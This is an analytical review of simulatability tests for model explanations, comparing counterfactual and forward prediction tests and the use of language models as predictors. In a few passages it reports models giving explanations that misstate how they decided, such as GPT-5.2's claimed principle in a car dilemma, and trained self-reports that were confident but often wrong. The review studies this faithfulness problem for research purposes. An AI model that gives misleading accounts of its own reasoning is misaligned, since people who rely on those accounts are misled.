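Without explanations, the predictors often expected the model's answer to change when it stayed the same. The predictor Qwen 3 32B made this mistake on 38.8% of the pairs with an unchanged answer, and Gemini 3 Flash on 17.2%. With explanations, the rates fell to 20.4% and 11.8%. Mayne and colleagues think the explanations corrected a bias.

Always copying the original answer would also eliminate errors on pairs where the answer didn't change, so the size of the improvement should be interpreted with care. With explanations, Qwen 3 32B's overall accuracy as a predictor rose by 11.9 points, from 65.0% to 76.9%, while its error rate on unchanged pairs fell by 18.4 points. If more than about 65% of the answers stayed the same, explanations must have made it less accurate on the pairs where the answer did change. Copying would then also have been more accurate than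 Qwen without explanations.

Mayne and colleagues considered a related objection, that any plausible explanation might help by tying the predictor to the original answer. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%.

They see this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack. The advantage is consistent, but other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the gain therefore came from a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model wrote it. *Would this change your answer?* tested for self-knowledge by having two models learn, from the same data, to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Neither was better at predicting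 itself.

Normalised gain also varied widely around the average from task to task. It was 42.8% on the diabetes records but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma model made predictions significantly worse. Gemma 3 12B's normalised gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the tidy records in Mayne and colleagues' test may be why explanations helped there but not in its own test on open-ended conversations.

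The best kind of explanation varied too. For the Qwen models, explanations written for users helped predictors more than the models' private reasoning, which was about five times as long. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, step-by-step reasoning helped far more than a short justification.

### Highly misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened for about 6% to 9% of the pairs with the commercial models and for up to 15% with the smallest open ones.

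In one of the car dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved and killed the men. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

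To see whether models hide their use of sensitive facts, Mayne and colleagues checked which changes made these failures more common. In the income task, failures were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The researchers concluded that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task, rather than trying to hide social bias.

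"Highly misleading" is too strong a name for this measure, which doesn't account for what the predictors said without the explanation. Some of these pairs may have been so hard that all five predictors would have been wrong anyway, and in others the subject model may have answered inconsistently. A stricter count would include only the pairs that at least one predictor got right before reading the explanation.

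## Whether the counterfactual test is the stricter one

One test is stricter than another if people who don't understand the subject model are less likely to pass it. Papers on the two simulation tests usually make narrower claims. Chen and colleagues write that the counterfactual test "requires the explanation to be generalizable", because the predictor has to apply it to inputs other than the one it explains. *Rules or Weights?* reports that counterfactual tasks are "inherently harder than forward tasks". Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead connect strictness to the forward test. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, a shorter version of their study with aliens, they report that Lipton considered simulatability the strictest notion of transparency, and they write that the forward question measures it directly.

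A harder test isn't always stricter. Printing the questions in tiny type would lower scores without better separating people who understand the model from people who don't. To show that the counterfactual test is stricter, one must find wrong or incomplete ideas about a model that pass a forward test but fail a counterfactual one, and show that few or none do the opposite.

### What would have happened

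The philosophical argument for counterfactual questions comes from James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). In his account, an explanation of an outcome has to let people work out how the outcome would have changed if the factors in the explanation had been different.

Barometers are a standard example in this debate. The reading often falls before a storm, so anyone who watches a barometer can forecast storms fairly well. But pushing the needle down by hand won't cause a storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both the low reading and the bad weather. Someone who knows only about the needle can't explain the storms they predict. The difference between predicting and explaining matters only when someone intervenes, which for Woodward roughly means changing one factor without affecting the outcome by any other route.

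Intervening on a machine-learning model is simple. In a counterfactual test, the experimenter changes one input, leaves the others alone, runs the model again and checks whether the predictor expected the result.

Interpretability researchers give similar reasons. *Would this change your answer?* holds that a faithful explanation, one that matches how the model reached its output, should show readers what would change the model's behaviour. Lage and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Tim Miller, who argued from social science research that good explanations are contrastive, meaning they show why one thing happened instead of another. Their own example is a fairness check, in which a person may want to know whether a model would have made the same decision about someone of a different race or gender, which is a question about an edited input.

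Woodward's account doesn't settle which test is stricter, because it concerns what an explanation has to contain, not how to test the people who read it. It also requires an explanation to answer a range of what-if questions, and in Woodward's view a relationship explains better if it holds under more kinds of change. A correct prediction about a single edit covers only a small part of that range.

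### Answers that the explanation can't contain

Chen and colleagues make the more practical argument that the explanation in a counterfactual test covers only the original input, so it usually can't leak the output the predictor has to work out.

This protection isn't complete. Some methods, such as the decision boundary method, explain an output by showing a change that would flip it. Suppose the explanation for the applicant with an income of 35,000 is "the model would have approved an income of 45,000", and the edited applicant earns 45,000. The predictor can then copy the answer from the explanation. Experimenters testing such methods have to make sure their edits differ from the changes in the explanations.

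The argument also works only against the shown design, since a forward test that withholds explanations prevents leakage just as well.

### "Bittersweet"

Hase and Bansal give an example of an explanation that is useful for some predictions but not for predicting the effect of an edit. Their network classified the following film review as positive:

> A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events.

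The edited version read:

> A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events.

The network classified the edited version as negative. Only 7 of 13 people predicted this after seeing explanations, and none of the explanation methods improved on the pre-test.

The Anchors rule for the original review was the single word "bittersweet". When that word is present, the network nearly always classifies the review as positive. The rule is therefore a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, because plenty of reviews without the word are positive too. Once the edit replaces "bittersweet" with "teary", the rule no longer applies, and the predictor has no information about what the network will do.

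The same thing can happen with the toy loan model. "Income below 40,000" is sufficient for the model to decline an applicant. If the experimenter raises an applicant's income to 45,000, someone who knows only this condition can't tell whether the model will approve, since the applicant may also have a recent default. An income of at least 40,000 is necessary for approval but not sufficient.

In a forward test that allows abstention, a sufficient condition would help because a predictor could abstain wherever the condition doesn't apply. In a counterfactual test with flips, the same condition often doesn't help the predictor on inputs where the output changes. Hase and Bansal concluded that better explanation methods will have to distinguish between sufficient and necessary factors.

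The other methods failed on this review in different ways. LIME listed five words, including all three that the edit replaced, but each weight was smaller than 0.04 and LIME's starting value was 0.91. Even with all five words gone, the estimated probability would still be strongly positive, so anyone who trusted LIME would have predicted the wrong output. The decision boundary explanation showed a different negative review, which called the film "sappy", and people couldn't easily tell whether that review resembled the edited one in the ways that mattered. The prototype was a positive review of another film, with no words marked as important.

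Hase and Bansal also describe an item where explanations seemed to help, a review beginning "Pretty much sucks" that the network classified as positive both before and after the edit. Of six people who saw LIME or prototype explanations, three correctly predicted the second classification in the pre-test and five did in the post-test. LIME had given positive weights to "funny" and "moment", and both words were still there after the edit. But a predictor who always copies the original output would also have been right about this review. The "bittersweet" item is more demanding because the output changed. Hase and Bansal chose both items as illustrations, and each has very few answers, so they show how an explanation can fail but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

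### Ann and Ben

Suppose the loan application form also asks whether the applicant owns a home, but the model doesn't use the answer. Of an experimenter's 100 applicants, the model approves 50, declines 30 who earn enough but have a recent default, and declines 20 who have no default but earn too little. Homeowners tend to have higher incomes and fewer defaults, so approving owners and declining everyone else would match the model's decision on 90 of the 100.

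Ann has noticed only the pattern with home ownership. Ben knows that the model declines incomes below 40,000 but doesn't know that it considers defaults. In a forward test on all 100 applicants, Ann scores 90%. Ben is right about the 50 approvals and the 20 applicants with low incomes but wrong about the 30 with defaults, so he scores 70%.

The experimenter then runs a counterfactual test, starting from applicants with no default who fit Ann's rule: approved owners and declined tenants. Half of the edits change only home ownership, and the other half move income across the threshold.

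When an approved owner becomes a tenant, the model still approves, but Ann expects it to decline. When an approved owner's income falls to 35,000, the model declines, but Ann expects approval because the applicant is still an owner. She makes the same mistakes with the declined tenants, so she scores 0%. Ben gets every item right because he ignores ownership and knows how the model uses income.

| Test | Ann (ownership) | Ben (income) | Someone who knows the whole rule |
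|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, all 100 applicants | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Edits to ownership | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Edits that move income across the threshold | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding a default to approved owners | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Ann's case is the best argument for the counterfactual test. Home ownership correlates with the model's decisions but doesn't affect them, and testing on ordinary applicants rarely shows this. She scores exactly 0% only because the experimenter started with applicants who all fit her rule. If one in ten were an exception, such as an approved tenant, she would be right about the edits to those applicants by luck and would score 10% overall.

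Ben's case suggests the opposite. He is missing half of the model's rule but still gets a perfect score on the ownership and income edits. Edits to defaults would reveal the gap, as the last row of the table shows, but the experimenter would have to think of making them. The forward test revealed it because the 100 applicants already included some with defaults.

Ann would still score 0% if the experimenter presented the same edited applicants as new people and never mentioned the originals, which would make the test a forward one. She looks only at whether each person owns a home, and the edited applicants have combinations of income and ownership that rarely occur in the original group. Her failure therefore doesn't depend on the counterfactual form of the question either.

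Experimenters can also find such combinations without editing any inputs. In Colin and colleagues' husky task, which was a forward test, a person who judged by the animal instead of the background would have predicted only about half of the outputs correctly. The test was therefore hard to pass with the wrong idea of which features the model used.

Editing does have a practical advantage, since the experimenter doesn't need to search for unusual cases. If nearly all owners in a data set earn well, it may include too few low-income owners for a test, but the experimenter can easily create more by changing the income figure.

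### What the original output gives away

For any edited input, the counterfactual question contains everything that the forward question does, and also includes the original input and the model's output for it. The extra information can't lower the best accuracy that a predictor could reach, because the predictor could always ignore it:

> best accuracy given x, y and x′ ≥ best accuracy given x′ alone

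x and y are the original input and output, and x′ is the edited input. The inequality holds for an ideal predictor, but people can do worse with more information, as some of Hong and Roth's volunteers did when an irrelevant detail distracted them.

The best-known use of the hint is the copy strategy, which scores well if few edits flip the output, but the original output can also make up for gaps in someone's knowledge. For example, an applicant has an income of 52,000 and a recent default, and the edit raises the income to 55,000. In a forward test, Ben would see an income of 55,000 and wrongly predict approval. In a counterfactual test, he also sees that the model declined this person at 52,000. He can infer that something besides income must have caused the rejection and correctly predict another one, even though he still doesn't know about defaults.

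The usual remedy is to give the predictor the same hint in the round without explanations, so that the gain measures only what the explanation adds. Mayne and colleagues do this, as do Hase and Potts (2026) in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, which trains language models to write reasoning that lets another language model predict their answers. Hase and Potts call an explanation actively helpful if the predictor is right with it and wrong without it, and actively harmful if the reverse is true.

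In one of their tests, the original question contains a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks a certain answer is right. The predictor has to work out how the model would answer without the cue. One set of cues, which Hase and Potts kept out of the training, changed the answers of the model gpt-oss-120b only about 16% of the time. Copying the original answer would therefore have been about 84% accurate. Instead of accuracy, Hase and Potts report the geometric mean of two success rates, one for answers that the cue changed and one for answers that it didn't:

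> G-mean = √(share of changed answers spotted × share of unchanged answers recognised)

A predictor who always copies the original answer gets none of the changed answers right and all of the unchanged ones, so the G-mean, the geometric mean of those two success rates, is 0. A predictor who spots 60% of the changed answers and recognises 90% of the unchanged ones scores √0.54, or about 0.73. Experimenters who can't balance the numbers of changed and unchanged answers can use the G-mean to give copying no credit.

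A balanced test or a G-mean removes the reward for blind copying, but people can still use the hint as Ben did.

### Three questions about the same rules

Lage and colleagues' study with aliens allows the most direct comparison of difficulty, because they attached different questions to the same kinds of rules. Each question came with a complete set of rules and three facts about an alien or its situation. For example, one rule stated that an alien wants dairy or vegetables when it is calm, or when it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. There were three kinds of question:

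- **Simulation:** choose a meal that the alien will like. This is the forward question.
- **Verification:** given a suggested meal, decide whether the alien will like it.
- **Counterfactual:** given a suggested meal and a change to one of the three facts, decide whether the alien's satisfaction with the meal would change.

Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept a total of 367 who got enough practice questions right and didn't take too long over any question. Half of the experiments replaced the meals with medicines and used symptoms as the facts. Each participant answered all three kinds of question. Each experiment varied the size of the rule set, the number of newly defined concepts in it, or how often the relevant facts appeared in the rules.

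The table compares verification and counterfactual questions with simulation questions. An odds ratio below 1 means that people were less likely to answer correctly than on a simulation question. People rated difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

| Experiment | Extra seconds: verification | Extra seconds: counterfactual | Odds ratio: verification | Odds ratio: counterfactual | Extra difficulty: verification | Extra difficulty: counterfactual |
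|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, size | 4.1 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 1.04 |
| Meals, new concepts | 15.4 | 19.9 | 1.7 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Meals, repetition | 13.7 | 16.6 | 1.2 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Medicines, size | 10.5 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 1.01 |
| Medicines, new concepts | 16.3 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Medicines, repetition | 13.0 | 20.3 | 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

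Counterfactual questions took longer than simulation questions, produced more mistakes and felt more difficult in all six experiments. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the differences were statistically significant except for time and accuracy in the medicine experiment with new concepts. (The text of the study gives the meal experiment as the exception for time, but its table of results shows the medicine one.)

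The size of the gap in accuracy varied a lot. If people answered 95% of simulation questions correctly, an odds ratio of 0.69 would correspond to about 93% on counterfactual questions, and one of 0.18 to less than 80%. Guessing can't explain the gap, because a blind guess would be right half the time on a counterfactual question, which has two possible answers, and much less often on a simulation question, where people had to pick from a list of foods or medicines.

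Lage and colleagues suggest that people answered a counterfactual question by first working out the result for the original facts and then accounting for the change. This seems plausible, because the question included a suggested meal but not whether the alien originally liked it. People had to apply the rules twice, and a mistake either time could make the answer wrong. They also had more to read. In the usual version of the test since 2020, the experimenter supplies the original output, so people can skip the first step.

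Participants also had the full rules in front of them throughout. Anyone who can use the rules to answer a simulation question also knows enough to answer the counterfactual one. The slower answers and extra mistakes therefore show that the counterfactual question took more work, but not that it required a better understanding of the rules.

Lage and colleagues found that new concepts slowed people down most, by up to about 20 seconds. Longer rules slowed them by about ten seconds, and repeated facts by at most a few. This order was the same whichever question they asked, so they concluded that future studies could probably use the simulation question to get the same results at lower cost, which weakens the case for counterfactual tests.

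Their conclusion is about kinds of complexity in visible rules, and it rests mainly on response times, because none of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. It doesn't follow that the two tests would also agree about explanations of a model that people can't see.

### Changing a wine until the model changes its mind

*Rules or Weights?* provides newer evidence that counterfactual questions are harder. In the main study, 340 people predicted how a small neural network would classify wines as low or high quality, or mushrooms as poisonous or edible, from six features. Each person saw a simplified description of the whole network, which was a weight for each feature, a decision tree, or a mixture of the two. Everyone first completed 40 forward trials with feedback, then 40 trials in which they had to change a single feature to flip the network's output.

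In the forward trials reported in detail, average accuracy ranged from 64% to 79%. In the second part, people who had seen weights flipped the output for the wines in 43.6% of trials, and those who had seen trees did so in 26.8%. The study attributes the difference between the two tasks to inverse reasoning, since people have to work back from the desired output to a feature and a value.

These percentages aren't comparable. A random guess in the forward task is right half the time, whereas the chance that a random edit flips the output depends on how many single changes would work. Sometimes perhaps none would, as for a loan applicant with both a low income and a recent default. The counterfactual task here is Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, in which people have to find the edit themselves.

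The fixed order is less of a problem for the claim about difficulty. People practiced on 40 forward trials before the counterfactual task, which should have helped them, although some may have been tired by then.

Part of the difficulty came from the explanations. The weights and trees only approximated the network, and the experimenters chose test cases so that the explanations matched its output 90% of the time. To find out how people reasoned, the experimenters simulated users who chose between several strategies. These simulated users succeeded more often when they made larger changes than the explanation required. This suggests that the explanations' thresholds differed from the network's real ones, so a person could read a tree correctly, move a wine just past the threshold and still fail.

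A forward test with ordinary wines would rarely reveal such an error, because most wines aren't close to the threshold. The counterfactual task was stricter in this respect, though it tested the explanation more strictly than the person using it.

### Knowing one case or knowing the model

Explanations from LIME and Anchors apply to one input and others like it. A counterfactual test also uses inputs close to the original, usually with the explanation still on the screen. Someone can pass by learning how the model treats small changes to one applicant, without knowing how it treats other applicants. For the applicant with an income of 35,000 and no default, "the model requires 40,000" is enough to predict the model's decision after any income edit.

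A forward test with explanations withheld requires a more general knowledge of the model than a counterfactual test does, because people have to apply what they learned to new applicants without seeing the model's output for a similar one.

*Rules or Weights?* found that how well people predict a network's outputs can depend on whether they can see the explanation. People who could see the decision tree predicted 78.7% of the outputs for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines. When the experimenters hid the tree, they predicted 63.9% for both. People given weights did about equally well with or without the explanation. On the wine trials without explanations, they predicted 72.3%, compared with 63.9% for people given trees. A forward test that always showed the explanations would not have revealed that people could read the trees but had trouble remembering them.

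How the explanations compared also depended on the task in this study. With explanations on view, trees were much better than weights for the forward task on mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%). On the same data, they did not differ significantly in the counterfactual task.

Hase and Bansal (2020) found that prototypes significantly improved people's accuracy on the counterfactual test but not on the forward test. The counterfactual test therefore doesn't seem to be stricter in the strongest sense, which would require any explanation that helps people pass it to also help them with the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help people only when they can see the prototypes and the input side by side, which the forward test didn't allow.

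The evidence is weak, however. The estimated effects of prototypes on the two tests differ by about 12 points. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95% margin on that difference is about 13 points, so it could be due to chance. The results are consistent with the view that neither test contains the other, but they don't prove it. The cases of Ann and Ben support that view better. They show that someone can pass either test, as experimenters often build them, with an idea of the model that fails the other.

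### When the claim holds

The counterfactual test is stricter than a forward test that shows the explanation of the test input, as long as the explanation doesn't already contain the effect of the edit.

The counterfactual test is stricter than a forward test on ordinary inputs if its edits separate features that usually occur together, such as home ownership and income. Such edits can reveal that Ann has mistaken a feature that only correlates with the output for one the output depends on. If the edits change only features the model uses, and change them in the usual combinations, she may predict the outputs as well on the edited inputs as on the originals.

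The edits also have to cover all the important features, or people like Ben get full marks for knowing only one. Experimenters don't always know in advance which features matter, so drawing edits at random across many features, as Hase and Bansal did for their tabular data, is safer than choosing a few by hand. Starting from many different original inputs reduces the risk that people pass by learning only how the model behaves near one input.

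For the counterfactual test to be strict, copying the original output must not help the predictor, either because half of the edits flip the output or because a score like the G-mean gives no credit for copying. The predictor must also be unable to answer from general knowledge. Hase and Potts went furthest in ensuring this. They had a language model write questions and kept only those on which the predictor's own answer differed from the subject model's, so a predictor that relied on its own opinion would be wrong. The resulting test is strict but unrepresentative, since it consists entirely of surprising answers.

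Even when all these conditions hold, there is no reason to expect the counterfactual test to be stricter than a forward test that withholds explanations and includes inputs with unusual combinations of features. Ann would fail the forward test because of the unusual combinations and Ben because of the defaults, and neither would have an original output to help them. The counterfactual question would still be better for studying whether declined applicants can tell what would have changed the decision, since that is what they want to know.

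## Using a language model as the predictor

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from people, while Mayne and colleagues' test of 18 subject models took about 1.26 million, all made by language models. Most recent studies use language models mainly because few researchers could pay people to make that many predictions. The project behind *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which extended a large earlier experiment and used four predictors, took 590 hours of computing on H100 chips.

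Using a language model also avoids the practice effects that complicate before-and-after tests with people. The experimenter can ask the pre-test and post-test questions in separate sessions, so neither memory of the first round nor fatigue can affect the answers in the second.

Replacing human predictors with a language model also changes what the score measures. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, a test without people is functionally grounded, so human experiments should first validate its score as a proxy for human understanding. Without that validation, a simulatability gain measured with GPT-5 mini shows only how much GPT-5 mini can infer from an explanation, given a particular prompt. That may be what a researcher wants to know if the explanations are meant for an automated auditor. If they are meant for loan officers, the researcher also needs evidence that the officers infer similar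 things from them.

### Do language models predict what people predict?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Chen and colleagues. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.486 against 0.504). Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each choose "yes", "no" and "can't tell" equally often, they will agree on a third of the questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on two thirds. GPT-4 therefore agreed with a person about as often as another person would have, but people often disagreed with each other. A simulatability gain depends on predictions made with and without the explanation. Chen and colleagues always showed the explanation, so their comparison doesn't establish whether GPT-4 and people make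 similar predictions without it.

Hong and Roth also used StrategyQA questions and GPT-4 as the subject model. Their language model predictor gave the same yes/no answer as the volunteers in 60.1% of cases in the round without explanations and 59.1% in the round with them. If the predictor and the volunteers each said "yes" half of the time, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa only about 0.2.

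Differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Hong and Roth used weaker or newer predictors than GPT-4, and their seven kinds of edit included odd hypothetical questions on which the volunteers did worse than chance. The volunteers also had to answer every question, and no predictor could have matched their guesses more than about half of the time.

### The same explanations with a stronger predictor

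Hong and Roth used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a weaker predictor and GPT-4.1 as a stronger one. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average for the weaker predictor, about 15 for the stronger one, and two for the volunteers.

GPT-4.1 gained less from explanations than GPT-3.5 Turbo partly because it had less room to improve. Without explanations, it was already right on 62.7% of the questions that the researchers had edited by adding facts, compared with 40.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

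The gains also depend on a rule that didn't apply to the volunteers. The language models could say they were unable to guess, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong answer. An explanation could therefore raise a model's accuracy just by making it more willing to answer. The table shows how GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to one set of edited questions, with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation. The last row is an estimate of the result if the predictor had been forced to guess and had been right half of the time.

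| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it answered | 44.2% | 77.2% | +33.0 |
| Accuracy on the questions it answered | 80.8% | 85.4% | +4.6 |
| Accuracy on all questions, abstentions counted as wrong | 35.8% | 65.9% | +30.1 |
| Accuracy on all questions, with forced guesses (estimate) | 64% | 77% | +14 |

More than half of the 30-point gain disappears under the rule the volunteers had to follow. The averages are also approximate, because the accuracy on all questions should equal the product of the two figures above it, and in several rows of the published results it doesn't.

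Hong and Roth also found that when GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the edited question, GPT-4.1 copied that answer 20 to 30 percentage points less often after seeing an explanation. Mayne and colleagues' predictors copied the original answer more often after seeing an explanation, because they had predicted too many changes without one. A language model can start with a bias toward keeping or changing the answer, and an explanation that corrects the bias will improve its predictions.

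*Would this change your answer?* provides the clearest case of dependence on the predictor. A language model agent searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour, edited the prompts, and ran the subject model repeatedly on each version. For example, when Gemma 3 27B had to explain a 50-line animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, it gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

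The predictor read the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and judged whether the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The five predictors ranged from Gemma 3 12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

The researchers then trained two subject models to write reports on their own behaviour. The training reports listed causes and the measured effect of each edit, such as how often the range was right after the parameters were renamed. After training, the models wrote similar reports about new behaviour without having run any experiments. These confident but often wrong reports helped the weaker predictors and hurt the stronger ones. The researchers think the stronger predictors were capable enough for the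 false details to mislead them. The stronger predictors also had less to gain, since they already predicted well from the conversation.

A researcher who used only Gemma 3 12B would have concluded that the training had improved the explanations, while one who used only Opus 4.8 would have concluded that it had made them harmful, and neither result is a measurement error.

A strong predictor can also change its answers in response to an explanation without predicting any better. *Would this change your answer?* gave predictors three tools that turn a subject model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved predictions by Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools did change the predictors' answers, but they misled the predictors about as often as they helped. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour without connecting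 them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, one tool's output included the causal link for only 0.6%.

### Predictors that already know the task

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) investigates whether a language model predictor uses the explanations at all. It repeats and extends *ConSim*, which used language models to compare concept-based explanations. A concept here is a pattern in the subject model's internal activity, which the experimenter describes with a few typical words. For a model that guesses people's occupations from their biographies, the concept linked to "dentist" might be described as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth".

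The test is a forward test with the explanations withheld:

1. The experimenter picks 40 texts that the subject model has classified, half of them wrongly.
2. The predictor reads a description of the task and the names of the classes.
3. In most conditions, it also sees 20 of the texts with the subject model's outputs. Depending on the condition, it may get explanations too, either of those outputs or of the classes in general.
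4. It predicts the subject model's outputs for the other 20 texts, without explanations.

The researchers repeated this with 50 random selections of texts for each setting. They used six datasets of film reviews, news articles, biographies and emotional messages. They tested concepts, word weights from LIME, and short justifications written by a small language model.

In the condition with the least information, the predictor got only the task description and the class names, and none of the subject model's outputs. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The subject model was wrong on half of the texts, so a predictor that always gave the true label would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, the predictor must also have correctly predicted at least 40% of the subject model's mistakes. Perhaps both models found the same texts confusing, or some of the "true" labels were doubtful.

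Adding explanations had little effect on the scores. For three of the four predictors, concept explanations generally raised the score by one to three points, and written justifications brought no reliable improvement. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest predictor, did worse with every kind of explanation. In Hong and Roth's study, by contrast, the weaker predictor gained the most, so weaker predictors do not consistently benefit more from explanations.

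The researchers suggest that the predictors were mostly taking a shortcut. Instead of working out what the subject model would do, they classified the texts themselves. Several findings fit this idea:

- The predictions in any two conditions were the same for 77% to 90% of the texts, even when one condition had explanations and the other had only class names.
- On one set of film reviews, the predictors given only class names matched the true label more than 90% of the time. They matched the subject model only about half of the time, as anyone would who simply judged the reviews correctly.
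- Two methods gave very different concepts for "dentist". One produced the dental terms above, and the other produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against the class. On the set of biographies that included dentists, the two methods had the same average score.
- The clearest gains came from messages with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where predictors did worse without explanations.

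Telling the predictors explicitly to reproduce another classifier's outputs, even when they disagreed with them, generally lowered their scores.

These findings don't prove that the predictors ignored the explanations, and the researchers don't claim they do. The explanations may have contained little that a predictor couldn't have worked out from the text. In this kind of test, a useless explanation and a useful one that the predictor didn't use can both produce a gain near zero, so that result is weak evidence against an explanation method.

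### Hiding the class names

*ConSim* tried to block the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". A predictor that identifies a biography as a dentist's then has to infer the matching label from the examples and explanations.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* shows that hiding the class names creates a new problem. It tests an explanation that contains only the name of the class, such as "surgeon" for a biography classified as "surgeon". When the predictor can see the class names, this explanation gives it no new information, and the score was only 0.002 higher than with no explanation. When the names are hidden, the explanation reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", so the predictor can go back to classifying the texts itself. In this setting, the explanation scored 0.138 above no explanation and 0.022 above the best real method.

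The same would happen with the toy loan model if the experimenter called its outputs Class_0 and Class_1. An explanation containing only "Class_1 means refusal" would let the predictor use its prior assumptions about who deserves a loan, without any information about the 40,000 threshold. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't be enough, because words like "teeth" and "dentistry" also reveal the class. Some of the real methods' success with hidden names may therefore come from the same leak.

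The paper recommends including more of the subject model's mistakes than would occur naturally, adding a baseline that only leaks the labels, and choosing new or difficult tasks that the predictor can't easily solve from its training. It also recommends repeating the test often enough for stable estimates, reporting effect sizes as well as significance, and reporting results separately for several predictors, favouring the better ones.

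Better predictors may follow instructions and explanations more reliably, but they also tend to predict well without explanations, which leaves less room to measure a gain. The paper tested only fairly small predictors, with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, on datasets that were almost certainly in their training data. Its findings may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

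### Quoted evidence against the model's own words

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) uses a language model predictor to compare feature attributions with the subject model's own explanations, two kinds of explanation that researchers usually evaluate separately. The researchers computed the attributions by altering parts of a passage and measuring the effect on the subject model's answer, then put them into words with a fixed template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

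The main predictor was GPT-5 mini. As a check, DeepSeek-R1 repeated the task for one subject model, Llama 3. The table gives the gain in exact matches, in percentage points.

| Explanation of Llama 3's answers | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 1.6 |
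| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The methods rank in the same order with both predictors, but the gains differ in size. With GPT-5 mini, quoting the most influential sentence looks nearly as good as step-by-step reasoning, but with DeepSeek-R1 it looks much worse. The predictors also often gave different answers. They agreed exactly on only 14% of questions with the rewritten attributions, which read more fluently than the template, and on only 53% even with step-by-step reasoning.

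It is also unclear whether the predictors saw the passage. The task definition gives it to them, but the prompts printed in the appendix contain only the questions, the original answer and the explanation. In one example, the new question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The passage doesn't mention this office, so the subject model answered that the question was unanswerable. Without an explanation, the predictor answered 1890. A predictor that had read the passage would probably not have made up a date.

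If the predictors didn't have the passage, quoted sentences and step-by-step reasoning may have helped mainly by giving them pieces of it. In the same example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, which reveals the answer. Randomly chosen sentences also produced a gain of 4.5 points, consistent with this explanation. However, the rewritten attributions usually contained much the same facts as the quoted sentences and hardly helped, so access to the passage can't fully explain the gains.

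The researchers also used a small "student" model as the predictor, trained to imitate the subject model's answers with or without its explanations. Step-by-step reasoning was the only kind of explanation that consistently improved the student. The attributions that had helped GPT-5 mini often didn't help the student. A student has to learn something from the explanations that it can use later, while GPT-5 mini only has to use the explanations it is given, much like the difference between a withheld and a shown forward test.

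### Checks before trusting the score

Most of these problems are cheap to detect, since the experimenter only has to run the predictor again under different conditions.

1. Give the predictor the task description and the possible outputs, and nothing else. If it scores almost as well as with explanations, the test mostly measures what it already knew.
2. Compare its predictions with the true answers as well as with the subject model's outputs. A predictor that matches the true answers much more often is solving the task itself.
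3. Test explanations that contain nothing specific to the subject model, such as the name of the output, a random sentence from the input, or another model's explanation. A method that can't beat these hasn't shown that it conveys anything about the model.
4. Check that the prompt contains everything that a human participant would see, including the passage or the original input.
5. Make the predictor answer every question, or report how often it abstained in each round.
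6. Repeat the test with predictors of different strengths and report each one separately. If a method helps one predictor and harms another, averaging the two hides the result.

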